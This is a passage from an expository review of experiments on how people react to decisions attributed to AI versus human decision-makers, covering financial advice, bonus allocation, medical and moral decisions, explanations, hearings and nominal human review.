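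Studies disagree about how the wording of the label affects people's responses. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to robots and other embodied AI, and milder ones to "AI assistants" or algorithms. Qin and colleagues found that people appreciated robots more than algorithms. These comparisons are unreliable because robots and algorithms do different jobs, so a study of hotel robots and a study of stock forecasts differ in much more than the label.

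Researchers can avoid this problem by changing only the wording. According to the news site Scoop, one team replaced "AI" with "ChatGPT" as the source of an investment forecast, expecting that a familiar name might raise trust. It did not, and investors may have trusted "ChatGPT" less than "AI". An employer therefore can't assume that naming a well-known product will make a notice easier to accept.

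Qin and colleagues found AI appreciation more pronounced in *between-person* designs, where each participant judges either an AI or a human, than in *within-person* designs, where each participant judges both. A likely reason is that seeing the two side by side draws attention to what the AI lacks, such as the ability to listen. Ben's situation is closer to a between-person design if he hears only that an AI set his bonus, and closer to a within-person design if he also knows that a manager set his colleague's.

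The results also depend on whether researchers measure attitudes or behaviour. Qin and colleagues found that people favoured AI more in what they said than in what they did. Some experiments on financial advice found the reverse.

### Preferring one adviser and following another

Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, asked people whether they would rather have financial advice from a human or an AI, then measured whose advice they followed. The Russian journalist Antipov (2026), in *Ненавидите нейросети? Это не мешает им влиять на ваш кошелёк*, describes their three experiments with more than 1,250 people, published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. Most participants chose the human. They then studied investments, made a provisional decision, received advice from a randomly assigned adviser and could change the amount,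 with real money depending on the result.

In all three experiments, participants followed the AI's advice about as much as the human's. In one experiment, participants who trusted AI less were more likely to want a human adviser, but they were no less influenced by the AI's advice.

The preference may have been too weak to change what people did. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023), a conference poster on two experiments from the same research, reported an average preference of 56.78 on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), with 50 meaning indifference. The first experiment had 138 participants and 32 rounds of investing, and the second had 578 participants and 26 rounds. On average, participants moved a little less than halfway towards the adviser's recommendation (a weight of advice of 0.43).

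People with strong preferences did follow their preferred adviser more. Musso (2024), in a conference abstract with the same title, suggests that which adviser people prefer is independent of which one they follow. That goes too far, because the employees most likely to complain about an AI-made bonus presumably have strong preferences.

Preferences stated in general terms can be larger. *Me vs. the machine?* asked 283 people about advice on ten topics and found an average of 62.87 on the same kind of scale, which is 12.87 points from the midpoint towards human advice. People preferred AI only for technology and software, and they preferred a human most strongly for dating and relationships. The reported *d* of 0.74 is larger than any average in the table above, but it appears to use the spread of people's averages across the ten topics, which is narrower than the spread of single answers.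 Dividing the 12.87-point preference by the also reported standard deviation of 28.01 gives 0.46. Effect sizes from different designs are often not comparable for reasons like this.

*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* found a wider gap between which adviser people chose and whose advice they followed. Across three experiments with 1,176 people, participants followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often than a professional's and were more satisfied with them. But when participants could choose their adviser in advance, most chose the professional. The paper attributes this to people being unsure what AI can do until they see the recommendations.

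In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a charitable donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also as more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the three groups, so neither adviser detectably influenced them, whereas both advisers influenced Musso's participants about equally. Either result could be described as "no difference in behaviour" between AI and human advice, and a group without advice helps tell them apart.

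A chatbot can also have more influence than a person. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, offered participants two index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, and one promoting the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. Human advisers with a financial incentive to persuade had significantly less effect. The chatbots and the humans wrote their own arguments, so this is not evidence about labels. The same caution applies to the donation experiment, where the chatbots gave more facts and reasons than the humans did.

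For decisions about pay or jobs, these experiments mainly suggest that asking people in a survey whether they would want an AI to decide is an unreliable way to predict how they will react to its decisions. Such a survey can overstate how much they will object, as it would have done for financial advice. It can also understate it, as in Chugunova and Luhan's experiment, where people mostly chose the algorithm but rated its decisions slightly lower than a human's.

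### Is the aversion disappearing?

Zehnle and colleagues found that responses to AI became less negative over the two decades they covered, most clearly in judgements of performance and competence. Overall aversion was close to zero in the most recent years. Li and colleagues also found that reluctance was decreasing. Qin and colleagues analysed articles only up to 2022, so their estimate of −0.50 comes mostly from people who had never used a chatbot like ChatGPT.

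A trend across experiments can reflect changes in what researchers study as well as changes in opinion. If early experiments asked about driverless cars and later ones about writing assistants, the average would rise even if nobody had changed their mind. Zehnle and colleagues have published their data and invite other researchers to add new results, which should make such shifts easier to check for.

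In Britain, by contrast, Devlin and Stilgoe report in *AI: the growing UK pushback* that general attitudes to AI have become more negative over the past three years and that people are deliberately limiting their use of it. They add that young adults use AI more regularly than others but also see more risks than benefits in it.

Both trends can be real, because people may rate AI as more competent each year and still object to its spread over jobs, privacy or the companies behind it. Qin and colleagues' framework gives another reason to doubt that aversion will vanish everywhere. As AI improves, people should see it as more capable than humans at more tasks, but they would prefer it only where they don't want personal treatment. In job interviews, much of the aversion might remain even if AI gets better.

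Zehnle and colleagues also found smaller effects in experiments that more closely resemble real life. People may react more strongly to reading about an imaginary AI than to dealing with a real one. This tendency has large exceptions, such as the warehouse workers' strong preference for an algorithm.

### From customers to decision subjects

Most of the people behind these averages were free to reject what the AI offered. An investor can ignore a recommendation and a shopper can use another service, but an employee can't decline a manager's decision to let an AI set their bonus. Li and colleagues found that acceptance depends on whether an AI only advises or carries out decisions itself. They had predicted lower acceptance when the AI carries out decisions, because people feel they lose control.

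*When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, an American Marketing Association summary of another meta-analysis, reports that people prefer human advice when they have to decide whether to follow it, but bystanders show no significant preference between human and AI content. The preference for humans also weakens when the matter has little personal relevance. People subject to a decision have no choice to make, like bystanders, but the outcome affects them personally. If personal relevance drives the preference for humans, surveys of the general public will underestimate how much the people affected object to AI decisions.

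The pooled data include some people subject to the decisions. Judging by their titles, roughly 20 of the 83 articles in Qin and colleagues' analysis concern hiring, the management of employees, university admissions, policing or government decisions. But many of the others cover topics such as restaurant robots, news writing and driverless cars, and some did not hold the output fixed. One reports that an automated scheduling tool improved both the schedules of hospital doctors in training and their satisfaction, so the doctors may have been more satisfied because the schedules were better. An average over such studies does not cleanly isolate the effect of disclosure, whether the comparison is with telling people that a human decided or with telling them nothing.

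The moderators are more useful than the averages for predicting how employees will react. Qin and colleagues' framework fits the warehouse workers' preference for an algorithm, since pick lists need no personal treatment. It also fits the finding that financial services employees did poorer work after feedback credited to an AI. But the warehouse experiment is among the studies the team analysed, so it isn't an independent test of the framework.

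Telling employees that an AI system decided their bonus could raise or lower their approval, depending on what the bonus rewards. If the company pays a fixed percentage of sales, employees may see the calculation as impersonal and think software is less likely to make mistakes or play favourites. If the bonus depends on who helped a struggling colleague or rescued a difficult project, they will probably want a person who knows what they did to decide.

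## Why does the author of a decision affect how it is judged?

Employees may prefer a manager who knows their work, but Ben's group could have other reasons to approve of a split less than Anna's group does. Ben may doubt that the AI could tell who deserved the money, or believe that only a person should judge another person's worth. He could also approve of the split more, because software has no friends among the staff to favor.

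Several of these reasons can operate at once, so an experiment that only finds that people judge AI and human decisions differently can't show why. To separate the reasons, researchers also vary something else, such as whether the result is good or bad, or how much people know about the case. Their experiments compare an AI's decision with one made by a human or a chance device, not with one whose author is undisclosed.

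### A clue to what people can't see

The black-box effect, which Paoli distinguishes from intrinsic aversion, arises when people treat a decision's author as a clue to facts they can't see.

Suppose one salesperson outsells another, and a provisional bonus split gives them €600 and €400. Half the time the difference in sales comes from better work, which makes the split fair, and half the time it comes from luck, such as a richer sales district, which makes the split unfair. The decision-maker looks into each case and either keeps the split or gives each €500.

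Take 100 cases of better work and 100 of luck. People believe that a manager would leave the split unequal in 70 of the first and 20 of the second. For a manager's unequal split,

chance that it is fair = 70 ÷ (70 + 20) ≈ 0.78.

Suppose people believe that an AI would leave 90 of 200 splits unequal, 50 where the inequality came from better work and 40 where it came from luck. The chance that one of its unequal splits reflects better work is then 50 ÷ 90 ≈ 0.56, compared with 70 ÷ 90 ≈ 0.78 for the manager. Someone whose approval follows these chances will approve less of the AI's unequal split, even without any prejudice against AIs. They need not think the AI is harsher, since both decision-makers leave 90 splits unequal, only that it is worse at telling work from luck. They will also approve less of the AI's equal splits, because only 60 of its 110 are fair (55%), compared with 80 of the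 manager's 110 (73%).

The label would raise approval if people held the opposite beliefs, for instance because they suspected the manager of rewarding friends. Either way, the gap in approval should close once people learn whether work or luck produced the difference.

The beliefs people use to judge a decision-maker can be wrong. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) reports five experiments with 2,699 people and traces reluctance to use medical AI to two causes. People found algorithms hard to understand, and they overestimated how well they understood doctors' decisions. Employees could likewise overestimate their managers' insight. People also have expectations about an AI's values. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports that people expect such advisors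 to lean towards whatever produces the most benefit overall, and that they distrust advisors who reason this way.

In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found that participants preferred a human medical provider to a computer even when the two had equal success rates. Participants compared two providers of a skin cancer screening, an emergency assessment or a pacemaker operation. The first provider was always human, and the second was either another human or a computer. Participants saw both success rates, so they could judge quality by track record instead of guessing. They marked their preference on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant indifference.

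Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) pointed out in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* that participants preferred the computer whenever it had the better record, with averages between 4.64 and 5.97. Differences in accuracy had two to three times as large an effect as whether the second provider was human. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute* that they had never claimed people always reject AI. They argued that people weigh the type of provider against accuracy and price. In another of their experiments, where accuracy ranged from 81% to 87% and prices from $20 to $60, the type of provider mattered slightly more than accuracy and much more than price.

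The preference for a human therefore remained, but a computer's better record outweighed it. If the label had mattered only as a clue to accuracy, people should have had no preference between a doctor and a computer they knew to be equally accurate.

### Results that nobody intended

People may mind a bad result less when nobody intended it. Economists study this with the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing, so a player who turns down €3 out of €10 gives up €3 to punish the proposer. Blount (1995), in *When social outcomes aren't fair*, found that people accepted unequal offers more often when a computer had drawn them at random than when another participant had made them. Players who cared only about the money would have responded to the same offer the same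 way in both cases.

Blount's computer had no intentions, but it also ran a lottery, which gave every player the same chance of a large share. People may have accepted its low offers because they considered the lottery fair. An AI that sets bonuses by performance doesn't use a lottery, so people wouldn't have this reason to accept its decisions.

Recent evidence on language models doesn't show the same leniency. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) examines what people consider appropriate when a model plays such games on a person's behalf. Participants considered rejecting a low ultimatum offer equally appropriate whether it came from a model or a human. In the *dictator game*, where the recipient can't refuse, they judged low offers less acceptable from a model than from a human. The study measured opinions about proper conduct, whereas Blount recorded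 which offers people would accept. The model also differs from a chance device because it acts for someone who gains from a low offer. An employee may see an AI-set bonus the same way, since the employer keeps whatever the AI doesn't pay out.

If intentions matter, they should matter for good results too, because a bonus from software doesn't express anyone's appreciation. An AI should therefore lose approval when it gives people good news and gain approval, or at least lose less, when it gives them bad news. Chugunova and Luhan found a hint of this pattern among people who gained or lost tokens, but it did not hold up in their pooled analysis.

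### No favourites and no grudges

Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Be Charmed*, asked 118 people to imagine applying for jobs at two companies, one where an experienced manager would decide and one where an AI would. On average, participants rated the AI as more impartial, with a score of 4.18 on a scale from −10 (the human is more impartial) to +10 (the AI is). Yet 76.7% wanted the manager to decide about them.

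Participants' other answers help to explain this. They thought the manager would give them a better chance of getting the job, and one objected that an AI "doesn't take into account my charm". Impartiality appeals to people who expect a human's bias to hurt them, but it takes away the advantage that others hope to get from that bias.

In a second experiment, 369 people chose between an impartial program and a human known to favour certain groups in hiring, layoffs, university admissions and loans. When the human's bias favoured them, 63% chose the human, compared with 19% when it worked against them. When they didn't know whether the bias would help or hurt them, 63% chose the program.

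Participants said which procedure they would prefer if they wanted to get the job, loan or place, so their answers may show which one they thought would help them get it, not which they considered fair. They were also told that the human was biased and the program wasn't, although real applicants seldom know whether either is biased.

In a third experiment, Claudy and colleagues gave a weaker hint of bias. They asked 318 people to imagine being a retail manager whose profession either respected them or looked down on them. Of those who imagined being respected, 19.3% chose an AI interviewer, compared with 41.4% of those who imagined being looked down on. Most people in both groups still chose the human. Suspicion of bias makes an AI more attractive, but it may take a known bias to make most people prefer one. Warehouse workers who distrust the person handing out pick lists may be closer to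 facing a known bias than ordinary job applicants are.

People also think AIs have fewer selfish motives. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, told 299 people that either an AI or an executive checked whether a bank followed its ethical rules. Participants rated the AI higher (5.24 against 4.21 on a seven-point scale) and suspected it less of hidden motives (3.02 against 4.36).

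To test whether motives caused the difference, Nyilasy and colleagues told some participants in a later experiment that the AI or executive had previously put profit before ethics. They expected the AI's advantage to disappear, but it stayed about the same. Motives could still be the cause, because participants still suspected the executive more than the AI. The scenarios also stated that executives' pay depended on profits, which gave people a reason to distrust the human. An AI's advantage would probably be smaller where a manager gains nothing from the decision.

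### What a number leaves out

A procedure can be impartial and still leave out what matters about a person. In *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) use the term *reductionism* for people's worry that an algorithm turns their qualities into numbers without putting those numbers in context.

In one experiment, 199 people read that a company was promoting or laying off half its workforce, and that either an algorithm or the division managers had chosen the employees. Participants rated the algorithm's decisions as less fair (4.21 versus 4.92 on a seven-point scale, *d* = 0.50). They believed that the algorithm considered more factors than the managers did (about 7.5 versus 6) but gave less weight to leadership, attitude and potential. The difference in fairness ratings did not vary detectably between layoffs and promotions, which counts against the idea that people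 forgive an AI for bad news because it meant no harm.

Unfamiliarity may also have contributed to the fairness gap. Participants rated the algorithmic process as much less typical than the human one (38 versus 67 out of 100), and people who found a process typical tended to find it fair. Beliefs about leadership and similar qualities still accounted for part of the gap after Newman and colleagues adjusted for typicality.

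Employees like an algorithm more when it considers those qualities, but still less than a human team that does the same. In the second experiment, 1,654 employees of a private university read about a possible new process for deciding promotions, layoffs, raises and pay cuts. Some versions relied on numbers such as hours worked, and others on qualities such as leadership. Employees preferred the versions based on qualities, whether an algorithm or a human team applied them, but the algorithm was slightly less popular in both. The overall gap between the algorithm and the human team was small, with a *d* of 0.11. By the conversion used for the pooled estimates, a gap of that size would lower approval from 62% to about 58%.

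Another experiment was about year-end bonuses like Anna's and Ben's. The 189 participants thought the process was less fair when an algorithm set the amounts than when staff set them and could consult an algorithm. This was true even if staff could adjust the algorithm's amounts by up to 10%.

Newman and colleagues tested whether people judge algorithms' decisions differently because they don't know what algorithms take into account. They had 213 students prepare for video interviews that could lead to job opportunities, and told them that either an algorithm or human professionals would score them. Half also read what the scoring would cover, including past achievements, vocabulary, facial expressions and tone of voice. Students who didn't read these criteria rated the two kinds of scoring about equally fair. Reading them made human scoring seem fairer but didn't improve ratings of the algorithm,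 apparently because students doubted that it could use such information well. However, a list of criteria doesn't explain an individual score or show that the scores are accurate.

Patients also worry that an AI will overlook their particular characteristics and circumstances, a concern Longoni and colleagues call *uniqueness neglect*. This could explain why participants still had a preference between doctors and computers when the two had equal success rates. A patient may accept that a computer is right 90% of the time but still fear that their own case will be among the 10% it gets wrong.

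Longoni and colleagues found that resistance to AI care was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unusual. It disappeared when the care was described as personalised, when it was for someone else, or when the AI only supported a doctor's decision.

The result for other people's care distinguishes uniqueness neglect, the worry that an algorithm will overlook one's own unusual circumstances, from reductionism, the worry that it will treat people as numbers. The 199 people who read about a company's promotions or layoffs and the 189 who read about bonuses considered the algorithm less fair even though they were onlookers. They can't have been worried about their own circumstances, but they may have been worried about reductionism. People subject to a decision could have both concerns, which is another reason not to estimate their reactions from those of onlookers.

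### A mind fit for moral decisions

Some people may object to an AI making a decision even if it decides well. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) suggests that people expect whoever makes a moral decision to have a complete mind, with both *agency*, the ability to think and plan, and *experience*, the ability to feel things like pain, fear and compassion.

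In one of their experiments, 240 people read that either a supercomputer or a state committee decided whether prisoners received parole. They rated how permissible this was on a five-point scale, giving the computer an average of 1.80 and the committee 3.42. The effect size (*d* = 1.61) was far larger than those in the personnel experiments. Participants also rated the computer lower on agency (2.73 against 3.88) and especially on experience (1.20 against 3.70).

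Some of this difference comes from how the committee and the computer were described, not just from the label. Participants read that the committee was made up of legal and mental health experts and community members, while the computer was a tool for calculations, estimates and decisions. They also read that parole depends partly on remorse and on victims' emotional testimony. Someone who cared only about expertise or public representation would have had reason to prefer the committee.

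In a better-controlled medical experiment, participants judged a decision by either a doctor or a computer to perform risky surgery on an injured child. The surgery succeeded, but participants considered the decision less permissible when the computer made it (2.71 against 3.43, *d* = 0.62). They knew the outcome, so fear of a bad one can't explain the gap. But they may have thought that the computer took an unreasonable risk and that the surgery succeeded by luck.

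Bigman and Gray found statistically that differences in perceived mind could account for much of the aversion to computers' decisions in several experiments. But people may rate a computer's mind lower because they dislike its decision. A better test is to change how much of a mind the computer seems to have. When a computer spoke in an expressive voice and claimed to have emotions, its rating for experience, the capacity to feel, rose from 1.14 to 1.95, but people did not find its decisions detectably more permissible. The test was limited because 1.95 is still far below the ratings people gave to humans. Bigman and Gray also suggest that a computer with feelings may unsettle people, which could have cancelled any benefit.

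The effect of evidence of skill depended on what participants were asked. When they had to choose between a doctor and a computer that both had a 75% success rate, 7% chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95%, 72% chose it. Other participants rated only one decision-maker, knowing that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. For both the doctor and the computer, a success rate of 95% instead of 75% made no detectable difference to how permissible participants rated the decision. People may want the more successful decision-maker for a particular operation without thinking that success gives it the right to decide. Perceived legitimacy is closer to the rating of permissibility than to the choice between decision-makers.

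If people object to an AI's lack of a mind, they should object less when the task is to apply moral rules that others have already set. Nyilasy and colleagues tested this with 302 people, who judged whether an AI or a human would produce more ethical results at a clothing company. On a scale from 0 (human) to 100 (AI), the average answer was 34 when the job was to decide which labour practices were acceptable and 47, close to indifference, when it was to enforce existing standards. When asked to explain their answers, 52% of the first group mentioned the emotion, subjectivity or complexity of moral decisions, compared with 33% of the second.

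A company could therefore expect less resistance if its pay agreement already defines a fair bonus and the AI only applies that definition. But applying a rule also takes less knowledge of individuals, so the result would be the same if people were worried about reductionism instead.

### What each explanation predicts

An AI's track record shows how often its decisions turn out well, but people need its reasons to understand how it reached a particular decision. An employee might learn that the AI is usually accurate and still not know whether it counted his overtime.

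| Explanation | When approval of the AI should be lower | When approval of the AI should be higher | Should the effect disappear once people see the reasons or the track record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label is a clue to hidden facts | People think the AI is worse at telling which results are deserved | People think the AI is better at this | Yes, if the information settles what people were guessing |
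| Intentions matter | The result is generous and people value the goodwill behind it | The result is poor and nobody seems to have meant it | No, because neither gives the AI an intention |
| An AI is more impartial | People expect a human to favour them | People expect a human to be biased against them | Only if the information shows that the human is equally impartial |
| An AI neglects what is particular to a case | Personal qualities or unusual circumstances matter | No gain predicted | Reasons could remove it if they show that the AI considered the individual; average accuracy may not |
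| An AI lacks a mind fit for moral judgement | The decision requires moral judgement | No gain predicted | No, although a better record may outweigh the objection |

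## Can explanations, hearings and human review restore acceptance?

Anna can ask her manager why she got €400, argue her case and complain to someone higher up. Ben may get only a figure on his payslip. If Ben's group approves of the split less than Anna's does, the cause could be that they were given no reasons and had no one to argue with, rather than the use of AI. An employer could then win back approval by improving the procedure while still using the AI to decide.

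To learn what people object to in an AI's decisions, researchers have to compare an AI and a manager who follow the same procedure and see whether the gap in approval closes. An employer might be content if an AI that gives reasons gets the same approval as a manager who gives none, but that result wouldn't show why people objected.

Research on human decision-makers suggests that a fair procedure should help restore acceptance. People accept a bad result more easily if they think the procedure was fair, which psychologists call the *fair-process effect*. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) summarises some classic findings. Folger (1977) found that having a say made people feel less unjustly treated even when it did not improve their result. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) found that having a say raised fairness ratings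 even when it came too late to change the decision. A review by Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) concluded that fair procedure matters most to people who get a poor result.

### Giving reasons

*Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) compared human and automated decisions that came with identical reasons. The 4,250 participants, recruited in Germany with quotas for age, gender and education, read official decisions about a refugee who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place and a student applying for a master's programme. Some participants saw letters signed by an official, and others saw unsigned letters stating that the decision was fully automated. Everyone used seven-point scales to rate the fairness of the decision and of the applicant's treatment, and Henning and Langenbach averaged the two ratings.

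The reasons came in five versions. In the daycare case, one letter refused the mother a place without giving a reason. Another added only that the authority allocates places under the "applicable regulations", which explained nothing. A third gave the general rule that places depend on the capacity of the centres a parent selects. The last two also applied this rule to her case. One explained that she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away, and the other that the centres she had named were full.

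| What the letter contained | Gain for a human decision | Gain for an automated decision | Remaining human advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | – | – | 0.58 |
| "Applicable regulations" only | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| General rule | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Rule, and what would have changed the result | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.21 |
| Rule, and what caused the result | 0.82 | 1.21 | 0.19 |

Giving reasons about the individual case removed about two-thirds of the gap. A plain dislike of automation can't explain this, because it would have left the gap unchanged. Perhaps people who saw an official's signature on an unexplained letter assumed that the official had looked at the case and had a reason, but didn't assume the same of the machine. Henning and Langenbach didn't measure these assumptions, so this is a guess, but it would fit the idea that people use who made a decision to infer what they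 can't see about it.

An automated decision with individual reasons scored about 0.64 points higher on fairness than a human decision with no reasons. This comparison may be the one that matters to an authority that has never explained its decisions, because its fairness ratings could rise if it automated them and started giving reasons.

When decisions came with individual reasons, the remaining gap depended on the case. It almost vanished for university admission (0.06 to 0.08 points) and fell from 0.63 to between 0.26 and 0.36 for daycare. For the refugee's transfer it was about 0.2, too small to distinguish from chance, but by a rough calculation from the reported figures, the true gap could still be 0.4.

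An empty reason that mentioned "applicable regulations" raised the fairness ratings of both kinds of decision without telling anyone anything. When a human decided on university admission, this reason worked about as well as individual reasons and better than stating the general rule. Henning and Langenbach wrote all the reasons themselves instead of taking them from a working system. They note that some machine-learning models are so opaque that nobody can say which inputs led to which result. An authority could attach a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the actual decision, and the applicant would have no way to tell.

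Explanations may also discourage people from challenging a decision. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. According to *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release from November 2026, explanations raised confidence in the reliability of the process from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation.

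The researchers attribute 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust to people feeling respected by the court. The press release doesn't mention a comparison group whose cases a judge decided without AI, so the figures don't show how much an explanation would narrow any gap in trust between AI and human rulings.

A fall in appeals is good only if the rulings people stop appealing are correct. A good explanation should make people less likely to appeal against a correct ruling and more likely to appeal against a mistaken one, because it helps them find the mistake. A fall averaged over correct and mistaken rulings can't show whether both happened. If an explanation merely reassures everyone, some people will give up appeals they would have won.

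### A hearing before a machine

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested whether a hearing matters when the judge is a computer. In two experiments, US participants read about consumer arbitration, bail or sentencing. The descriptions varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether there was a hearing, and whether the decision was interpretable, meaning that a person could understand how the judge had reached it.

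Participants considered human proceedings fairer overall, but a hearing raised the fairness ratings of both human and AI judges. Hearings and interpretable decisions also narrowed the gap between the two, which Chen and his co-authors call *algorithmic offsetting*. An AI judge that holds a hearing can seem as fair as a human judge who doesn't, so offsetting is a better argument for using AI judges where people currently get no hearing than for replacing human judges who already listen.

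Chen and colleagues also found that participants' doubts about an AI judge's accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the gap than doubts about whether it would understand the parties or let them speak. They suggest that evidence of superior accuracy could eventually close the gap. But their analysis was exploratory, and people who already consider a proceeding unfair may call it inaccurate for that reason. Bigman and Gray's medical experiment also counts against the suggestion, since a better success rate did not make people rate a computer's decision as more permissible.

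### A person who decides and a person who checks

Many institutions have an official review what the AI recommends. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) asked 7,651 people to judge decisions about bail, sentences and arbitration claims. Some decisions came from a person alone, some from an algorithm alone, and some from a person who had consulted an algorithm but kept the final say. The fairness gap between human and AI decisions disappeared when the human had the final say, even if that person barely scrutinised the recommendation. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

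Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn of *human-washing*, where nominal oversight makes people accept a flawed algorithmic process. An institution that cares only about approval has no reason to pay for careful review if minimal review earns just as much approval.

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, also found a large benefit from human review. They told 223 people about a city that uses AI to detect illegal holiday rentals. In one version, the AI's assessment led directly to a warning letter. In the other, a civil servant evaluated the AI's output and decided whether to send one. Participants rated the process 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale when the civil servant decided.

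Participants also rated the decision-maker higher on ability, benevolence and integrity, and its perceived ability and integrity statistically accounted for the difference in fairness ratings. Benevolence rose from −1.68 to −0.49 on a scale from −3 to 3, so participants still didn't see the city as kind. Whether the AI followed fixed rules or calculated probabilities made no detectable difference to perceived integrity. The experiment didn't include a city that worked without AI, so it can't show whether involving the civil servant raised ratings to the level such a city would have received.

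Earlier experiments, including one by Yurrita's team, had found no detectable benefit from human involvement. In those experiments, a person supervised the AI, for example by checking cases where it was unsure. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that participants responded this time because the human made the final decision.

This would also explain why people in the court experiments cared so little about how thorough the human review was. They may respond to who formally decides rather than how much work that person does. The bonus experiment by Newman and colleagues is consistent with this, since giving staff limited power to adjust an algorithm's amounts didn't close the gap. If this explanation is right, an employer could win approval for AI-set bonuses by having a manager sign off on each one without reading it.

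Even reviewers who read the recommendations do not necessarily improve them. In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 participants chose whether to get recommendations for a prediction task from an algorithm or an equally accurate human. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and the preference grew by 7 percentage points if they could monitor and adjust the recommendations. But they were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was among the least accurate, and letting them adjust the recommendations made the final decisions less accurate.

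The decisions weren't about these participants, so the loss of accuracy is more relevant here than the 7 points. Suppose an AI gets 10 of 100 bonuses wrong. If a manager corrects 2 of these but changes 5 that were right, 13 bonuses will be wrong, yet employees may still prefer the process with the manager.

Reviewers can also adopt the AI's mistakes. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people judged defendants accused of various crimes, with support from what they believed was an AI system. Incorrect support affected their judgements. A defendant who is reassured by having a human judge may therefore be relying on someone who repeats the AI's error.

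### Do people value procedure only because it corrects errors?

An applicant might want an appeal only because the employer's system makes mistakes, in which case a more accurate system would need fewer safeguards. They might also want one as a sign that the employer takes people seriously, however accurate the system is.

Wang and colleagues tried to separate these motives with a *conjoint experiment*, in which people choose between options that differ in several features at once. A computer sets each feature at random, so researchers can calculate how much each one affects the choice. In this experiment, 1,919 US job seekers each made eight choices between two hiring systems. For each system, they read who made the decisions, what share of qualified applicants it wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether it offered an explanation, a human evaluation from the start, a human re-review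 after rejection and an independent bias audit.

| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance that job seekers chose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens first and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI deciding alone | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| Human re-review after rejection | 15.6 |
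| Human evaluation available from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

People had to pick one of two systems, so the average system had a 50% chance of being picked. Averaged over all the other features, the chance was about 32% for systems in which the AI decided alone and 61% for systems in which it only made suggestions.

If applicants wanted an appeal only to correct errors, its value should rise with the error rate. A rough calculation shows by how much. Cutting wrongful rejections by 20 percentage points added 28.5 points to a system's chances, or about 1.4 for each point of error. Suppose applicants expect an appeal to reverse half of all wrongful rejections. Then

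value of an appeal = 1.4 × half the error rate.

The appeal should be worth about 21 points with 30% wrongful rejections and about 7 points with 10%, a difference of 14 points between the least and most accurate systems.

Wang and colleagues found no such rise. They had decided in advance to treat a change of up to 5 points as negligible, and the 90% confidence interval for the appeal stayed within 3 points of zero. The changes for the option of a human evaluation and for the bias audit also stayed within the 5-point limit. Having a human involved was worth 28.5 points at an error rate of 10%, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%, so there was no sign of growing demand for error correction there either.

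Applicants also slightly preferred a human reviewer who received the AI's suggestions to one who saw only the applications that had passed the AI's screening. Only the reviewer who receives suggestions can accept an applicant the AI would reject, yet the preference for that reviewer did not grow as errors became more common.

These results are evidence against a simple error-correction account, but they don't establish that applicants value procedure for its own sake. Wang and colleagues point out that people may trust an appeal less when the employer's system makes many mistakes, which would cancel out their greater need for one. Applicants may also have used a simpler method than the calculation above, such as counting the attractive features in each list, especially by their eighth comparison.

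The estimates also show how an employer could gain approval while making worse decisions. On average, adding a human raised approval about as much as cutting the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected from 30% to 10%. A system that involves a human and wrongly rejects 30% would therefore be about as popular as an AI that decides alone and wrongly rejects 10%, even though it would turn away 200 more of every 1,000 qualified applicants. These are averages, so not every applicant would find the two systems equally acceptable.

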